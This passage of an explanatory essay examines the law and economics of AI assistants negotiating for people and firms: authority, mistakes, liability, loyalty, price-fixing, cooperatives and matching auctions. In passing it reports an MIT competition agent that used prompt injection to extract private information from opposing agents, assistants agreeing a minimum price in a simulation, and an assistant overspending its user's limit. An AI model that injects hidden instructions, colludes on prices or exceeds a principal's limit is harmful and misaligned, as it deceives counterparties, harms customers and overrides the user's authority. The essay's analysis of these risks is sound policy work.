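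These rules help a small party enforce a deal. If the chain's assistant agrees to pay the farm within 14 days, the chain can't back out on the grounds that no employee approved it. But the rules also make it harder for a small party to get out of a bad deal, such as when an assistant buys the $900 iPhone for a principal who hoped to spend $500.

If a human agent had bought that phone, the principal could argue that the agent lacked authority. An agent generally binds the principal when it acts within the powers the principal gave it, or when the principal led the other side to reasonably believe it had the power to act. A seller who knew about a $500 limit couldn't enforce a $900 deal. French law has a similar concept, the mandate, which Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* traces to the Civil Code of 1804. The person who receives a mandate may not act outside its terms.

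How far courts will apply these principles to software is uncertain. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary that US courts often consult, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. On that view, the assistant cannot exceed its authority because it has none, and its user could be responsible for whatever it agrees to.

### Mistakes

Under the US Act, a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can cancel the error's effect if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions about returning what they received, and not have benefited from it. A farmer who types 1,000 crates instead of 100 into a chain's chatbot might qualify. The rule doesn't clearly cover a mistake by the farmer's own assistant.

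The Model Law comes closer to addressing that problem. It bars the other party from relying on an automated system's action if the system's user couldn't reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. An offer of $9,000 for a used lamp would probably meet this test. An offer of $900 for a phone that usually sells for $1,000 probably wouldn't, because the seller has no reason to suspect a mistake.

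In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades made after a fault on a cryptocurrency platform. One trader's program had sold ether, a digital currency, at about 250 times the market rate. The platform reversed the trades, and the trader sued. The majority looked at what the trader's programmer had known when he wrote the program, and upheld the contracts because he hadn't set out to exploit a mistake. This approach is hard to apply to a language model, because no programmer chose the particular offer or the reasons for it.

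Other laws may help, depending on who the principal is. A consumer in the European Union can usually cancel an online purchase from a business within 14 days without giving a reason, so many buyers of overpriced phones could get their money back. The farm has no such right when it sells to the chain.

Payment systems can also stop some mistakes. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes new services from Mastercard, Visa and PayPal for purchases by AI agents, as well as digital wallets that let users cap how much an agent can spend. Such a cap works even when the model fails to follow its instructions. But the assistant might agree to pay $900 before the payment fails, and the seller could then claim that a contract exists.

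### Who answers for the assistant

An assistant isn't a legal person, so it can't own money, be sued or have legal duties of its own. The other party has to bring any claim against the principal or the company that supplied the assistant.

In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this argument.

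The law is less clear on when a principal can recover a loss from the assistant's provider. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) sets out two main options. Under negligence, a party pays if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer or the business deploying the system pays regardless of fault. Strict liability protects users more but might discourage companies from offering useful assistants.

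Shahidi and colleagues consider the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive the most advanced attempt to address the problem, because it extends liability to software and its updates. But it would do little for someone whose assistant negotiated badly, since it covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not financial loss alone. The $400 the iPhone buyer overspent would therefore not be covered. A supermarket chain may be able to negotiate compensation for such losses into its contract with a provider, while a household usually has to accept the standard terms.

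### The negotiating norms Anthropic is reportedly considering

On 18 October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to NDTV Profit's summary, the company wants to understand how lawyers represent their clients while honouring fair outcomes.

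Under the American Bar Association's model rules, the client decides whether to accept a settlement. An assistant that followed this rule would consult its user before every deal. That would use up the time the assistant was meant to save, and could lead people to block good trades, as in *Choose Your Agent*. A narrower rule might require the assistant to consult its user only when an offer raises something they never discussed. If the chain asked the farm to sell to nobody else, for example, the farm's assistant would check with the farm before answering.

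Another question is how far an assistant should trust the other side's agent without becoming ever more suspicious. One of the most effective entrants in the MIT competition, an assistant called Inject+Voss, used prompt injection, which Clubic describes as hiding instructions in messages so that the opposing agent gives away private information. An assistant that ignored everything the other side said would be safe from this trick, but it couldn't learn that the farm cares most about the payment date.

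The same model rules for lawyers would give a smaller party only limited protection. They forbid lawyers from knowingly making false statements of material fact to the other side, but by convention, statements about what a client would accept usually don't count as material facts. An assistant that followed these rules couldn't invent a rival offer, but it could probably still exaggerate how much the payment date matters to the chain, which is how the farm ended up with 15 points instead of 20.

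Anthropic has also considered digitally signed documents that would confirm a user's instructions and objectives and the rules the assistant must follow. These could support the user in court. If the iPhone seller had seen a signed limit of $500, the seller would have found it much harder to claim that the buyer's assistant appeared to have authority to pay $900. But a seller who sees the limit knows to ask for $500. To avoid revealing the real limit, the user could sign a somewhat higher one, or state only what the assistant can never agree to, such as an exclusive contract.

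Keeping a principal's identity private can help either the smaller or the larger party. Shahidi and colleagues mention that Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously, and they suggest that AI agents could help users keep their identities private in the same way. Anonymity could protect a household that a seller would otherwise know to be desperate. In Disney's case it protected the larger party, since landowners who knew the buyer's identity could have asked for more.

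### Buying together and fixing prices

If the hotel and the two cafés order cooking oil together, they may be cooperating with competitors. Competition law often allows this. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery*, a US Supreme Court case from 1985, concerned a cooperative through which about 100 office-supply retailers bought their stock. The Court recognised that such a group can save its members money and help them compete with larger rivals.

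The case arose because the cooperative had expelled one retailer without a hearing. The Court held that the expulsion wasn't automatically illegal. The excluded retailer first had to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something rivals needed to compete. The law therefore gave small retailers some freedom to combine but didn't guarantee any of them membership.

In *United States v. Topkins* (2015), David Topkins pleaded guilty to fixing the prices of posters sold on Amazon and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine. He and other sellers had agreed on prices and used pricing algorithms to carry out the agreement. US law treats an agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal in itself, so prosecutors did not have to prove that the sellers were large. If real companies' assistants agreed on a minimum price for water, as the models did in the vending simulation, the companies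 would also risk prosecution.

A cooperative can lower its members' costs and leave them free to set their own prices, so some of the saving may reach customers. The poster sellers' agreement, by contrast, created no saving, and their gain came from their customers.

A buying group can still do harm if it becomes large enough to force suppliers' prices down. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat joint purchasing as unlikely to cause concern if the members' combined share is no more than 15% in each of the markets where they buy and sell. A group should also share only the information it needs. An assistant that orders oil for the hotel and the cafés needs to know how much each one wants, but it doesn't need to discuss their menu prices.

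The rule on price-fixing can also work against small firms. Two farms whose assistants agree on a minimum price for lettuce are competitors fixing a price, even if the chain that buys from them is far larger. The United States has allowed farmers to market their produce through cooperatives since the Capper–Volstead Act of 1922. Small firms in other industries may have no such exemption.

### The argument that bargaining will become cheap

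Shahidi and colleagues build on Ronald Coase's 1937 account of why firms exist. Anyone using a market has to find out prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that the other side keeps them. Economists call the costs of this work transaction costs. The paper's central claim is that AI agents could do all of it at very low cost, which would make many new agreements worthwhile.

Suppose a better contract between a retail chain and a small supplier would create a joint gain of $200 a year, but negotiating it would take $300 of staff time. Both would stay on standard terms, as Walmart and its neglected suppliers did before the company used a chatbot to negotiate. If an AI assistant could negotiate the contract for $2, the two parties would have $198 to share.

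The saving could help inexperienced parties most. A family that buys a home once in ten years may face someone who sells homes every week. Shahidi and colleagues argue that an assistant could draw on experience from millions of transactions to give the family the bargaining power of a frequent buyer. An assistant can also start negotiating earlier and continue for longer. If the farm's assistant begins talks in the spring, before the farm needs cash to pay its pickers, delay may hurt the farm less.

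But cheap negotiation doesn't determine who gets the $198. Even if negotiating costs nothing, parties that hide their true values will miss some worthwhile deals, a problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified.

The paper includes several caveats. When everyone can send applications and offers for almost nothing, recipients may get more than they can sensibly judge. Employers already report receiving several times more job applications than before. Sellers also found ways to make comparison harder on the internet, which many economists had expected to eliminate price differences by making sellers easy to compare. Assistants that reveal their users' preferences could let sellers charge each person closer to the most that person will pay. A few large AI companies might gain most from the change if users have no good alternative to their assistants.

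### Certification and minimum terms

Project Swap's researchers suggested a certification, according to Realtid. It could include an exam on whether an assistant stays within its limits and walks away from bad deals. The exam would need many trials. If an assistant never breaks a limit in 300 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it breaks one less than 1% of the time. It could still commit nearly 100 breaches in 10,000 negotiations.

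Providers also update their models often, so a certificate could soon describe a system that nobody uses. Expensive exams would favour the largest providers, and Shahidi and colleagues warn more generally that dominant firms may shape regulation to protect their position. Even a good exam sets only a minimum, so two assistants can both pass while one consistently gets better prices than the other.

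Legislators can protect some terms directly. European Union rules generally require larger buyers to pay smaller suppliers of perishable food within 30 days, whatever the parties agree. Such a rule would move the farm's payment date closer to what it wants, even if its assistant negotiated badly. But the chain might respond by offering a lower price, and a farm that could wait for its money could no longer accept late payment in exchange for something it values more.

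### A duty of loyalty

Human agents generally have to act in their principals' interests and avoid undisclosed conflicts of interest. Since an AI assistant can't owe this duty, a law would have to place it on the provider. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring to a market from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A platform's own agent may work more smoothly on that platform, but it can steer users towards deals that benefit the platform. A duty of loyalty would forbid this, or at least require the platform to disclose it.

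The duty is hard to apply when one company supplies both assistants in a negotiation, as Anthropic did in its two markets. A law firm generally can't represent both sides of a deal without their informed consent. A strict version of that rule would stop two customers of the same AI provider from negotiating with each other through their assistants, so the provider would need a way to keep the customers' information and interests separate.

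Loyalty also doesn't protect people outside the relationship. A perfectly loyal assistant might join a cartel if that made its principal richer. In Project Swap, according to Clubic, assistants that also had to look after the other participants accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as ruthless ones. A strict duty to get the best result might forbid such consideration unless the principal asked for it.

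### Equal access

Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace* describes a kind of loss that goes unnoticed. To prevent such losses, governments could subsidise capable assistants, or a marketplace could supply the same assistant to everybody.

Competition may make some of this unnecessary. Shahidi and colleagues point out that software, unlike a star negotiator's time, is easy to copy, which should keep prices down. But if better results require more computing power, providers could charge high prices for high-stakes negotiations and offer price-sensitive users a slower, free version. *Virtual Agent Economies* adds that assistants may negotiate so often that small differences in ability add up to much larger inequalities.

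Even if the parties had equally capable assistants, the farm's poorer fallback and need for cash would still weaken its bargaining position. If the marketplace chose the assistant, the parties would also have to trust the assistant not to favour the marketplace's best customers.

### Auctions and matching rules

A market could give everyone the same budget rather than the same assistant. *Virtual Agent Economies* adapts an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which each user's assistant would receive an equal amount of a special currency and bid for shared resources, such as computing power, access to data or a place at the front of a queue. The aim is to pass the envy test, which requires that no user would prefer another user's purchases and unspent currency to their own.

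Suppose Ana and Ben each start with 100 credits. Ana's assistant buys a fast computing slot for 70, leaving her 30, and Ben's buys access to a dataset for 40, leaving him 60. The result passes if neither would swap their purchase and remaining credits for the other's.

Assistants could also use the currency to pay for concessions. The paper describes two assistants that want the same holiday accommodation. One gives way in exchange for credits from the other, which it can spend on something its principal cares about more. This is a side payment, but since everyone starts with the same amount, a rich user can't simply outbid a poor one.

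The proposal has serious limits, several of which the paper acknowledges. A more capable assistant may bid more cleverly or get more out of what it buys. If a better assistant could have won the dataset for 25 credits, Ben has wasted 15, yet the result still passes the envy test as long as he doesn't want Ana's bundle. If Ben's assistant applies the test for him, it could misunderstand his tastes and miss real envy. People without an assistant would need some other way to take part.

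The credits must also stay partly separate from ordinary money, because if users can freely buy more, their budgets will soon be unequal again. The auction covers only resources the group shares. The chain owns its shops and the farm owns its lettuce, so equal credits wouldn't change what either could do without the other.

Matching rules offer another way to make bargaining skill matter less. Shahidi and colleagues suggest wider use of deferred acceptance, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In a job market with fixed terms, it works like this:

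1. Each worker's assistant applies to the worker's favourite employer.
2. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the others.
3. The assistants of rejected workers apply to the next employer on their lists.
4. The process continues until no rejected worker has anywhere left to apply, and the provisional matches become final.

No worker and employer would then both prefer each other to what they have. A worker's assistant can't gain by misstating the worker's preferences, so a cheap assistant does as well as an expensive one if both know what their workers want. That condition is hard to meet, because workers would have to rank far more jobs than they could compare by themselves. Shahidi and colleagues cite early work in which language models used people's written descriptions to rank many tasks more accurately than people ranked a few.

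The division depends on which side makes the offers. Each worker gets the best job they could have in any stable arrangement if workers apply to employers, and the worst if employers make the offers.
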